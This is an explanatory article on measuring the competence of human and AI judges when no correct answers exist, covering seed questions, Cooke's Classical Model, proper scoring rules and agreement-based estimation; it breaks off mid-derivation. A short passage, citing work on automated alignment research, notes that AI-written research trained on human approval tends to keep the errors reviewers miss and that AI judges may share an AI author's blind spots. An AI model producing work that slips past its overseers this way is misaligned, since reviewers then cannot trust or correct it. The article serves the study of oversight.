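# Measuring the competence of human and AI judges when no correct answers are available

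## What competence means when the answer cannot be checked

A judge is a person or an AI system whose verdicts or estimates other people rely on. Conservation agencies ask ecologists to estimate the future of a reef, and AI developers ask large language models to grade the output of other language models, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". An assessor can easily measure how good a judge is when the ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the judges, is available. This is difficult for target questions, where someone wants a judgment but no ground truth is available.

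There are two main ways to measure judges' competence when their answers cannot be checked. The first is to score them on seed questions, which are questions from their field whose answers the assessor knows, or will soon know, but the judges do not. This method developed in expert elicitation, the structured collection of estimates from specialists. The second is to infer competence from the judges' own answers, mainly from how much they agree. The problem has become pressing in AI because overseers, the judges who supervise AI systems, increasingly face work they cannot check themselves.

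### A panel without an answer key

Suppose a research institute has 100 reports, written by AI agents, on the safety of a new AI model. A panel of three human experts and two AI models must pass or fail each one. A report is sound if correct work supports its conclusion and flawed otherwise. Nobody has a list of which reports are sound.

In October 2025, the Agents4Science conference invited papers with AI systems as their main authors and used AI systems as reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Three language models scored 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the models' reviews, and the programme committee accepted 48. The organisers had earlier refined the models' instructions on papers from ICLR, a machine-learning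 conference, to bring the models' scores closer to those of human reviewers. This makes a model better at predicting reviewers' opinions, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers were right about the ICLR papers, which had no answer key either.

The verdicts matter more when the reports concern AI safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a programme in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next AI system is safe to deploy. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where success is verifiable and experts agree on it, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Nearly everyone can recognise a bus in a picture, even though few could define what makes the picture show one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is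 systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of laboratory tests implies about a model's behaviour after release. On these tasks, a panel's approval does not show that a report is correct.

### Three ways for the truth to be missing

A report might claim that a new training method halves how often a model deceives its users, that the method would have prevented a particular incident last year, and that the finding is important enough to guide next year's research. Each claim lacks a known correct answer for a different reason.

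Another laboratory could settle the claim about the deception rate by repeating the work, but that would take several months and a lot of computing. The claim has a correct answer, which is just slow or expensive to get. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, describe the same situation in ecology, where collecting new data can involve considerable delay and cost. Long-range forecasts also have answers that come late. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use the example of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.

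Ordinary scoring still works for such questions, within a budget. The institute can pay to replicate ten reports and score every judge on those ten. It should draw them at random, because replicating only the cheap ones would measure the judges' accuracy only on reports that are cheap to replicate. Ten reports also give an imprecise estimate. If a judge gets eight right, the 95% confidence interval for that judge's true accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%. The institute could instead record the verdicts and wait, but that doesn't help anyone who must decide this month.

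The claim about last year's incident also has a true answer, but nobody will ever observe it, because the developers did not use the method. Karger and colleagues describe the same problem in public policy. A government either imposes a mask mandate at a given moment or does not, so nobody can count the deaths under both. In AI safety, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, researchers cannot place a possibly dangerous system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Instead, they test proxies, such as the system's honesty in artificial settings, and argue from the results.

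Accuracy still has a meaning for these questions, because a verdict is right or wrong even if nobody can check it. But an assessor can only estimate accuracy indirectly, from scores on similar questions with known answers or from the pattern of the judges' verdicts. Both methods assume that this evidence reflects accuracy on the target question, and the assessor will never be able to test that assumption against the answer itself.

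The question of whether a finding is important enough to guide research may have no single right answer, because competent people can weigh novelty against rigour differently without any of them being mistaken. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such rating tasks indeterminate. Its examples include rating the toxicity of a remark, which can depend on cultural context. If an assessor scores judges on such a task against a gold label, the rating that evaluators treat as correct, the score mostly measures how closely the judges agree with whoever chose that label.

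Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable, instead of making them choose one. Suppose ten experts all consider "pass" reasonable for a report, and four of them also consider "fail" reasonable. If they have to choose, those four may all write "fail", and the six-to-four split looks like a dispute about facts. The response sets would show that all ten accept a pass. An assessor can then check whether a judge's answers match those of a named population, such as senior researchers in the field. Experts can still make mistakes, such as misreading the abstract, and Guerdan and colleagues model these separately from real differences of interpretation.

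These categories are easy to confuse. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, lists both long-range scenarios and the insightfulness of explanations as topics that resist objective scoring. Time will settle many long-range scenarios, but there may be no fact about which of two explanations is more insightful. A method that estimates hidden truths makes sense for the scenarios. It will also produce numbers for insightfulness, but those numbers may not correspond to any fact.

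### The components of competence

Even when a right answer exists, a judge can be good in one respect and bad in another. Suppose the panel must also estimate how many errors each report contains and give a range.

*Accuracy* is closeness to the truth. If a report contains 10 errors, an estimate of 12 is off by two. For pass-or-fail verdicts, accuracy is the share that are correct.

*Calibration* is how well a judge's stated confidence matches the judge's record. Hemming and colleagues give the standard example of a well-calibrated expert, whose 80% ranges contain the truth in 8 cases out of 10. Likewise, if a well-calibrated judge gives each of a set of reports a 70% chance of being sound, about 70% of them should turn out to be sound.

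*Informativeness* is how narrow a judge's ranges are. "Between 9 and 12 errors" is more useful than "between 0 and 100", but the wider range is more likely to contain the true number, so judges often have to trade informativeness against calibration. A judge who knows that 90% of the reports are sound can be perfectly calibrated by answering "90%" for every report, but those answers don't help decide which reports to fail.

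*Consistency* is giving the same answer to the same question on different occasions. An expert who passes a report in March, forgets it, and fails the identical report in May is inconsistent.

*Bias* is error that leans in one direction. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, talking to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, contrasts it with noise, the variability of error, and gives the equation that connects them:

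mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a judge reads the report with 10 errors three times and estimates the number of errors as 12, 14 and 16. The estimates are too high by 2, 4 and 6, so the mean squared error is (4 + 16 + 36) / 3, or about 18.7. They are too high by 4 on average, so the squared bias is 16. Their variance around their own mean of 14 is about 2.7, which is the squared noise. An assessor who does not know the true figure can compute the squared noise from the estimates alone, but not the squared bias, which makes up most of this judge's mean squared error.

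Variation among several judges can be measured without a correct answer. In what Kahneman calls a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic case to employees who do interchangeable jobs and looks at how much their answers vary. Kahneman counts only unwanted variability as noise, and nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical, so a wide spread of answers to an indeterminate question need not be a fault.

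Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) divide competence differently in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, treating an AI judge as a measuring instrument. Besides validity and resistance to bias, they ask whether the judges' errors are independent and whether the records are good enough to reconstruct how a verdict was reached. Independence of errors is a property of the panel, not of any one member, and it determines how much a second opinion adds.

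### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A judge who gives pass-or-fail verdicts can fail a sound report or pass a flawed one. *Sensitivity* is the share of sound reports that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of flawed reports that the judge fails. Suppose 90 of the institute's 100 reports are sound, and that one judge passes everything while another reads carefully but is somewhat strict.

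| | Passes everything | Reads carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90 of 90 (100%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Specificity | 0 of 10 (0%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Accuracy with 10 flawed reports in 100 | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy with 50 flawed reports in 100 | 50% | 80% |

On accuracy alone, the institute would prefer the judge who passes every flawed report. If half the reports were flawed, the ranking would reverse, although neither judge had changed. The institute has to decide how much worse it is to pass a flawed safety report than to fail a sound one, and it needs both rates to do so.

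Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show what the two rates do to a raw pass rate. The careful judge passes 72 sound reports and 2 flawed ones, 74 in all, and so understates the true share of 90%. A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers it:

share sound = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the careful judge this gives (0.74 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.90. For the judge who passes everything, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible, because the verdicts contain no information about the reports. Statisticians call that denominator J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to publish it along with sensitivity and specificity.

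All of this arithmetic depends on knowing which reports are sound. Lee and colleagues assume that humans can tell, and treat the human verdict as the truth, but the institute cannot make that assumption.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement between judges is a poor substitute for accuracy, partly because some of it happens by chance. Two judges who each pass 90% of reports at random will agree on 82% of them (81% where both pass and 1% where both fail). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could take. If two judges with these pass rates agree on 85% of reports, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

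Kappa does not correct for errors that judges share. Bowkis and colleagues cite the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely but wrongly accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They expect AI-written research to make the problem worse. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents trained on the same data may also make the same mistakes, and by the same reasoning an AI judge may miss errors that a closely related AI author missed.

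Disagreement between judges gives firmer information about their errors than agreement does. If every report is either sound or flawed, exactly one judge is wrong whenever two judges differ, so two judges who differ on 20 of 100 reports have made at least 20 errors between them. Their agreement on the other 80 doesn't show how many more errors they made, because both could be wrong on every one.

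Measurement specialists distinguish reliability, which is whether an instrument gives the same reading again, from validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, illustrate the difference with a judge who must choose the better of two answers and always picks the first. This judge's choices are perfectly repeatable but maximally biased. An assessor can detect the bias by swapping the order of the answers, without knowing which is better.

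Matching trusted labels does not prove validity, although *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes the belief that it does as nearly universal. If the sound reports in a test set happen to be longer than the flawed ones, a judge can score well by favouring length. Behavioural tests check validity more directly by changing the report and observing the verdict. An *invariance* test changes only something irrelevant, such as formatting, and the verdict should stay the same. A *directional expectation* test makes a change that should move the verdict in a known direction, such as removing an experiment's control group, which should move it towards "fail". A judge who passes every report does perfectly on invariance tests but fails every directional test.

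A reliability figure may not describe the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines statistics from educational testing that need only one round of marking and no known answers. When one AI judge marks every report using one set of instructions, its marks vary because of both real differences between the reports and its own errors, and no calculation on those marks can separate the two. The same judge will look more reliable on varied reports than on similar ones. Zhu concludes that any statement about the judge requires either known answers or deliberate changes to the judge, such as rewording its instructions.

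### Three sources of evidence and what each assumes

Seed questions have known answers. The institute could add to the pile some reports in which it has planted errors, and others whose results a second laboratory has privately confirmed. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the best-known method of this kind, weights experts by their scores on such questions. The method depends on transfer, the extent to which competence on seed questions carries over to target questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, list transfer among the model's main assumptions. They see no reason to believe that skill at one type of task carries over to a different type, and recommend asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the target questions. Planted errors could fail to match the target questions if they are cruder than the errors AI agents make unprompted. The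 judges must also not know the answers already, because an expert who has heard about the replication, or an AI model whose training data included it, would be answering from memory rather than judgement.

Measuring a judge's agreement with other judges requires no known answers. Latent-variable models estimate the true answers and the judges' competence together from the verdicts, treating both as unobserved. The basic models assume conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one judge's error gives no information about another's. Using latent-variable models also requires some reason to think that the judges do better than chance overall, because a panel that was wrong on every report would produce the same pattern of agreement as one that was right on every report.

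The easiest evidence to collect is whether a judge agrees with itself when shown the same report again, perhaps in a different format or with reworded instructions. If the question has one right answer, a judge that both passes and fails an identical report must be wrong once, so inconsistency is clear evidence against the judge. Consistency is evidence in the judge's favour only on the assumption that the verdicts are steady because they depend on the soundness of the reports, and not on their length, their polish or a fixed habit of the judge.

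## What a score on seed questions measures

Cooke, Mendel and Thijs (1988) introduced the Classical Model in *Calibration and information in expert resolution; a classical approach*, and Cooke developed it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The model is named after classical hypothesis testing because it treats an expert's stated probabilities as a hypothesis and uses seed questions to measure how well the facts support it. The method has barely changed since. In the 2021 interview *Building on Foundations*, Cooke mentions one cosmetic revision to the formula for informativeness.

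### From three percentiles to a weight

Suppose the institute wants to know how often various AI models deceive their users, as a percentage of conversations. A second laboratory has measured the rate for ten of the models but has not published the results, so these ten can serve as seed questions. For each model, an expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The expert thinks the true rate has a 5% chance of being below the lowest figure, an even chance of being below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the highest. The three figures divide the possible rates into four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

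The quantity has to be continuous, or close to it. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert estimating how many of ten coral reefs will become diseased. If the expert's middle estimate is one, the only lower number they can give for the 5th percentile is zero, which implies a 5% chance that a negative number of reefs will become diseased.

The assessor counts how many true values fall in each interval, divides by the number of seeds, n, and calls the resulting shares s. The mismatch between s and p is their relative information:

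I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

It is zero when the shares equal the stated probabilities and grows as they diverge. Suppose that for Expert A the counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1. Then 2nI(s, p) is

2 × 10 × [2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89

If the true values fell into the intervals independently and with the stated probabilities, this number would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a value from this distribution is at least as large as the one observed. For Expert A it is 0.83. Expert B gives narrower ranges, and the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, which raises the mismatch to 15.0 and lowers the statistical accuracy to 0.002. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly in only about two of every thousand sets of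 seeds.

To score informativeness, the assessor first fixes a full range for each question. This can be 0 to 100 for a percentage. Otherwise it is the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, usually extended by 10% at each end. The assessor then spreads the expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals and compares the result with a flat distribution over the full range:

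informativeness = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Here each r is the share of the full range that the interval covers. On a scale of 0 to 100, percentile values of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15, while values of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, so doubling the width roughly halves the score in this case. Values of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, despite their wider spread, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The expert's overall informativeness is the average score across the seed questions.

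The assessor multiplies each expert's two scores, sets the product to zero if the expert's statistical accuracy is below a chosen cutoff, and divides each product by the panel's total. In the table, Expert B is three times as informative as Expert A.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| 2nI(s, p) | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.002 |
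| Informativeness | 1 | 3 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.005 |
| Weight without a cutoff | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

Expert B would have to be about 460 times as informative as Expert A to get the same weight. Within a panel, informativeness typically varies by a factor of less than three, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude (Cooke 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*). Cooke chose the two measures so that narrow ranges could not make up for poor calibration.

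The combined forecast for each target question is the average of the experts' distributions, using these weights. If an expert with a weight of 0.8 gives a 30% chance that a new model deceives users in more than one conversation in 100, and an expert with a weight of 0.2 gives an 80% chance, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 40%.

Theory requires a cutoff for statistical accuracy but does not determine its value. Informativeness has no upper limit, so without a cutoff an expert could in principle offset a tiny statistical accuracy with extremely narrow ranges. Some assessors use 0.05 or 0.01. Others choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the highest product of statistical accuracy and informativeness on the seed questions, which usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. An assessor could instead search directly for the weights that give the best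 combined forecast. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, rejects this because the resulting weights generally do not reflect how well each expert performed, and because it would encourage experts to slant their answers.

### What statistical accuracy leaves out

Statistical accuracy depends on how often the true values fall in each interval, not on how close the expert's best estimates (the medians) are to those values. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, compared the statistical accuracy of 526 experts from 49 studies with the average percentage error of their medians. The rank correlation was −0.25, so experts with better statistical accuracy had only a weak tendency to make smaller errors.

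An expert can even get a lower score because their medians are exactly right. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give identical 5th and 95th percentiles on ten seed questions. The first expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values. The second gives different medians on four questions, each exactly equal to the true value. A true value equal to the median is counted in the interval below it, so the second expert's counts are 1, 6, 2 and 1, and their statistical accuracy is 0.39, compared with 0.83 for the first.

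Hanea and Nane say that both experts are well calibrated and warn against reading much into the gap. But the gap still affects their weights, and if the two are equally informative, one gets 68% and the other 32%. Some gaps like this are inevitable because statistical accuracy is a p-value. When a hypothesis is true, its p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so two perfectly calibrated experts can get very different scores by luck. A score of 0.002 is good evidence of poor calibration, but a score of 0.8 is hardly better evidence of good calibration than 0.4.

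The score also describes the whole set of answers, not any single one. On 20 seeds, an expert could give absurdly low ranges for one question, absurdly high ranges for another, and very wide ranges for the other 18. If the true value fell below the expert's median on nine of those 18 and above it on the other nine, the statistical accuracy would be a perfect 1. The wide ranges would reduce the expert's informativeness somewhat. In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke accepts that experts could game the system but thinks it would be easy to spot.

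### Sampling error with few seeds

Studies usually use ten seed questions, which give only a rough measurement. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives ten 90% ranges, there is about a 7% chance that three or more will miss the true value. An overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of missing at most once and so appearing well calibrated. Cooke reports simulations in which ten seeds revealed only large differences between experts. He defends the number as a compromise, since more questions would burden the experts and the differences within real panels are usually large. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds for a study with up to 35 target questions and a workshop of at least a day.

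Having few seeds also distorts the score. With ten, no expert can score above 0.83, because the ideal counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5, and actual counts must be whole numbers. A score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds. The chi-square approximation is also poor with so few seeds.

Scores from studies of different sizes are not directly comparable. If Expert B had answered 20 seeds with the same shares in each interval, B's statistical accuracy would fall from 0.002 to about 0.000001, although B would be no more overconfident. To compare two studies, the assessor should therefore use the smaller number of seeds in the formula for both.

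The choice of seeds also matters, because experts tend to err in the same direction on the same question. Nane and Cooke illustrate this with a 2018 study of ice sheets that had 20 experts and 16 seeds. They recorded where each true value fell in each expert's distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Differences between questions explained about 55% of the variance in these positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. This suggests that another set of 16 questions could have changed the whole panel's scores together. The experts may still have differed in skill, because an overconfident expert who misses equally often in both directions has the same average position as a calibrated one.

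### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

A scoring rule is strictly proper if judges get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. Suppose a judge thinks a report has a 70% chance of being sound, and the assessor's penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a sound report and 0 for a flawed one. The judge can expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so it pays to exaggerate. The Brier score, a common alternative, squares the distance. The expected penalty is then 0.21 for saying 70% and still 0.30 for saying 100%. In general, a judge who believes q and says r can expect a Brier score of

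q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The judge controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when r equals q.

Cooke objects that rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads. Each toss gets a Brier score of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands, so the expert's average is the same after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails. Yet 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence against the expert's probabilities. Each toss is scored separately from the others, so adding up the scores cannot recover that evidence.

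Cooke's other example has two weather forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts, giving 100 days a 5% chance of rain, 100 days a 15% chance, and so on up to 95%. One is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5 of the 5% days and 15 of the 15% days. The other is badly miscalibrated. It rains on 1 of the 100 days at each probability below 50%, and on 99 of the 100 days at each probability above 50%. The miscalibrated forecaster has the better average Brier score, about 0.09 against 0.17 (Brier's original formula doubles both figures). Cooke warns against basing any decision on such miscalibrated forecasts.

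That warning is too strong. Suppose a farmer covers a crop whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. The farmer would leave the crop uncovered on 125 rainy days by following the calibrated forecaster, but on only 5 by following the miscalibrated one, and would cover it on the same number of days in both cases. The miscalibrated forecaster does at least as well at every other threshold. The Brier score captures this ability to tell wet days from dry ones. The miscalibrated forecasts would mislead someone who needs the probabilities themselves, such as an insurer who expects 45 claims from the 45% days and receives one.

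Cooke has good reason to put calibration first, since the Classical Model exists to supply probabilities for risk calculations. His alternative scores a whole set of answers by comparing the expert's average stated probabilities with the observed frequencies. With the cutoff, the product of statistical accuracy and informativeness is strictly proper in this sense, but only in the long run, as the number of seeds grows. The Brier score is strictly proper for a single question, suits events that either happen or do not, and needs no minimum number of seeds. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project used it to identify "superforecasters" of current events. In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke praises that project but says it needed too much time and too many participants for most scientific and engineering problems.

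### Comparisons of alternative scores

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to quantities such as deception rates. It adds up the squared differences between the expert's cumulative distribution and a step function at the true value. Its size depends on the units, so an assessor cannot sensibly add a score in metres to a score in micrograms. Narrow ranges can also make up for missed values. Nane and Cooke consider a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An expert who spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 0.7 rules out 30% of the true values, and one who spreads it evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 rules out 60%, but both have an expected CRPS of 0.197.

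Nane and Cooke therefore tested a rescaled version of the CRPS. They replaced each true value with v, its position in the expert's own distribution, so that v = 0.5 means the true value equals the expert's median. The score becomes v² − v + 1/3, where lower is better. This removes the units, and the exact distribution of the total is known, so the chi-square approximation is unnecessary. Combined forecasts that weighted experts by this score had an average statistical accuracy of 0.35 by the Classical Model's measure, against 0.37 for Classical Model weights without an optimised cutoff and 0.50 with one. These figures come from the same seeds that set the weights, which favours the optimised version. The typical error of the medians was slightly lower with the rescaled CRPS, at 82% against 90% for the unoptimised weights.

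But experts can improve their rescaled score by giving wider ranges than they believe are right, because the score is lowest when every true value equals the expert's median. The score also treats v = 0.4 and v = 0.6 alike, so an expert who always overestimates can score the same as one who errs equally in both directions. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that the rescaled version is not a proper scoring rule.

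In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) compared five measures on the same 49 studies. For every measure except chi-square, the assessor must guess the shape of the expert's distribution between and beyond the stated percentiles. Rongen and colleagues tried two shapes, flat segments and a smooth curve called the Metalog.

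| Measure | What it responds to | Experts above 0.05, flat segments | Experts above 0.05, smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (Classical Model) | Counts in the stated intervals | 27% | 27% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Largest gap between observed and expected positions | 58% | 49% |
| Cramér–von Mises | Overall gap | 62% | 48% |
| Anderson–Darling | Overall gap, with more weight on the extremes | 46% | 17% |
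| Rescaled CRPS | Distance of each true value from the median | 32% | 18% |

The share of experts who pass as well calibrated thus ranges from 17% to 62%, depending on the test and the assumed shape. Rongen and colleagues also simulated experts with known biases to see which faults each measure detects. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises measures were the least sensitive to overconfidence, the most common fault in real panels. The rescaled CRPS did not detect systematic overestimation, and it gave underconfident experts better scores than perfectly calibrated ones.

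The choice among the other four measures made little difference when every expert kept some weight, but much more when an optimised cutoff concentrated the weight on one or two experts, because an expert who does best on one measure may not do best on another. Rongen and colleagues advise against the rescaled CRPS and keep chi-square as the default, mainly because chi-square needs no assumption about the shape of an expert's distribution. Seventeen of the studies had also asked for the 25th and 75th percentiles. When Rongen and colleagues hid those figures to test the two assumed shapes, neither shape predicted them well.

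### Seed questions for pass-or-fail verdicts

The institute's main task is to pass or fail reports, and a verdict contains no probabilities to test. The Classical Model has a version for discrete questions, but Hanea and Nane note that it has rarely been applied and needs many more seed questions. The simplest alternative is to count correct verdicts.

Suppose a judge is right about 45 of 50 seed reports. The judge's estimated accuracy is 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of about 0.79 to 0.96. A second judge who gets 40 right has an interval of about 0.67 to 0.89, which overlaps the first. A better test compares the two judges on the seeds where they differ. If the first judge alone is right on nine seeds and the second alone on four, two equally good judges would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time. Fifty seeds are therefore not enough to show that the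 first judge is better.

The rate that matters most may depend on far fewer seeds. If only ten of the 50 reports are flawed and the judge correctly rejects seven of them, the estimated specificity is 0.70, with an interval of about 0.40 to 0.89. Estimating a rate near 0.90 to within about five percentage points takes roughly 140 seeds, and for specificity all of them must be flawed reports. Even a judge who makes no mistakes on 50 seeds could plausibly have an error rate of nearly 6%.

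If the judges give probabilities instead of verdicts, the assessor can use the Brier score and learn more from each seed. A judge who gives a flawed report a 55% chance of being sound has made a smaller mistake than one who gives it 99%, but both would score the same in a count of correct verdicts.

### The transfer assumption

All of these intervals describe the judge's performance on questions like the seeds. To apply them to target questions, the assessor must assume transfer. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the assumption is that

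P(pass | sound target report) = P(pass | sound seed report)

P(fail | flawed target report) = P(fail | flawed seed report)

Applying a seed score to the target questions assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. Overall accuracy can still differ if the share of flawed reports does. For percentile estimates, it assumes that true values fall into the expert's four intervals with the same long-run frequencies on target questions as on seeds.

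An assessor who only wants to decide which judges to weight most needs the differences between judges to carry over from the seeds to the targets, but not the scores themselves. If every expert is more overconfident on the targets than on the seeds, the seed scores will overstate how well they do on the targets, but the best expert on the seeds may still be the best on the targets.

Cooke's usual reply to sceptics supports only this weaker assumption. In *Building on Foundations*, he describes one expert who is accurate and informative on the seed questions and another who is massively overconfident, and asks whether anyone would weight them equally on the target questions. Most people would not. But a safety decision may depend on whether the better expert's 90% ranges contain the true values for 90% of the target questions, and the comparison doesn't show that they will.

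Transfer holds by design when the seeds are a random sample of the target questions, as when the institute replicates ten randomly chosen reports. Only sampling error then remains. In other cases it can fail for several reasons:

- **The seeds come from a neighbouring subject.** Hanea and Nane describe a study of a parasite in a species of oyster that it had only recently infected. No data existed, so the seeds concerned the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. An expert could know those cases well and still misjudge the new one.
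- **The task is different.** Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.
- **Checkable questions are easier.** If planted errors are cruder than real ones, a judge could catch all of them and miss most of the real ones.
- **The judge has a stake in the targets.** An expert whose company would profit from a particular answer has no reason to slant the seeds. Cooke recalls one expert, in all his panels' applications, whose business interests he suspected of influencing the answers.
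- **The judge changes.** An expert who receives feedback on the seeds may widen later ranges, and a developer may update an AI judge between the test and its use.
- **The targets share a hidden premise.** Ten unrelated seeds give a judge ten separate chances to be right. If every target report assumes that a model's honesty in laboratory tests predicts its honesty after release, a judge who wrongly accepts that premise could be wrong about all of them at once.

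Assessors can test part of this assumption by using some seeds to set the judges' weights and scoring the combined forecast on the rest, a procedure called cross-validation. Cooke explains that studies rely on it because the true answers to target questions seldom emerge in time. Cross-validation can reveal scores that are mostly luck, but it tests only whether performance on some seeds carries over to other seeds. If the targets differ from all the seeds in the same way, it will not detect the difference.

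## Estimating competence from agreement between judges

An assessor without seed questions can still compare the judges' verdicts. The agreement rate between two judges is weak evidence of their accuracy. With three or more judges, though, the agreement rates between pairs constrain one another, and under certain assumptions they are enough to estimate each judge's accuracy. Statisticians, epidemiologists and anthropologists each developed versions of this idea in the 1970s and 1980s, and researchers now apply similar models to AI judges.

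### Three judges and three agreement rates

Suppose three judges pass or fail the same large set of reports without consulting each other. The first and second agree on 74% of the reports, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The assessor assumes conditional independence and that each judge is as accurate on sound reports as on flawed ones.

Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then

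agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Let c be twice a judge's accuracy minus one, so that c is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is always right. The equation then simplifies to

2 × agreement − 1 = c₁c₂

The three agreement rates give c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.64. If c₁ is 0.8, then c₂ is 0.6 and c₃ is 0.4, and the judges' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

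But c₁ could also be −0.8, which makes the other two values negative and the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. Both solutions fit the verdicts perfectly, however many reports there are, so the assessor has to assume that most of the judges beat chance. They don't all have to, because a single judge who is usually wrong will agree with each of the others less than half the time.

The agreement rate between two judges is not enough to determine how accurate each one is. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but it also fits one perfect judge and one who is right 74% of the time. Adding a third judge who guesses at random doesn't help, because a guesser agrees with each of the other two half the time, however accurate they are.

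The estimates are also sensitive to chance. On 100 reports, each agreement rate has a standard error of more than four percentage points. If the second and third judges happened to agree on 58% of the reports instead of 62%, the first judge's estimated accuracy would rise from 90% to 99%, and at 56% agreement it would be 107%, which is impossible.

Once the assessor has the accuracies, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that each report is sound. Suppose half of all reports are sound. If the first two judges pass a report and the third fails it, the probability is

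(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7) = 94%

If the first judge passes a report and the other two fail it, the probability is 49%. A majority vote would treat both splits as equally decisive, although the probability in the second is close to 50%.

### Judges who lean towards one answer

This calculation goes badly wrong when judges favour one answer. If three judges each pass 90% of reports at random, any two of them agree on 82% of reports by chance, and the formula gives c = 0.8, or an accuracy of 90%.

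Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, avoid this error by using covariances. The covariance of two judges' verdicts is the share of reports that both pass, minus the product of their separate pass rates. If s is the share of reports that are sound, and J is again sensitivity plus specificity minus one, then

covariance = s(1 − s) J₁J₂

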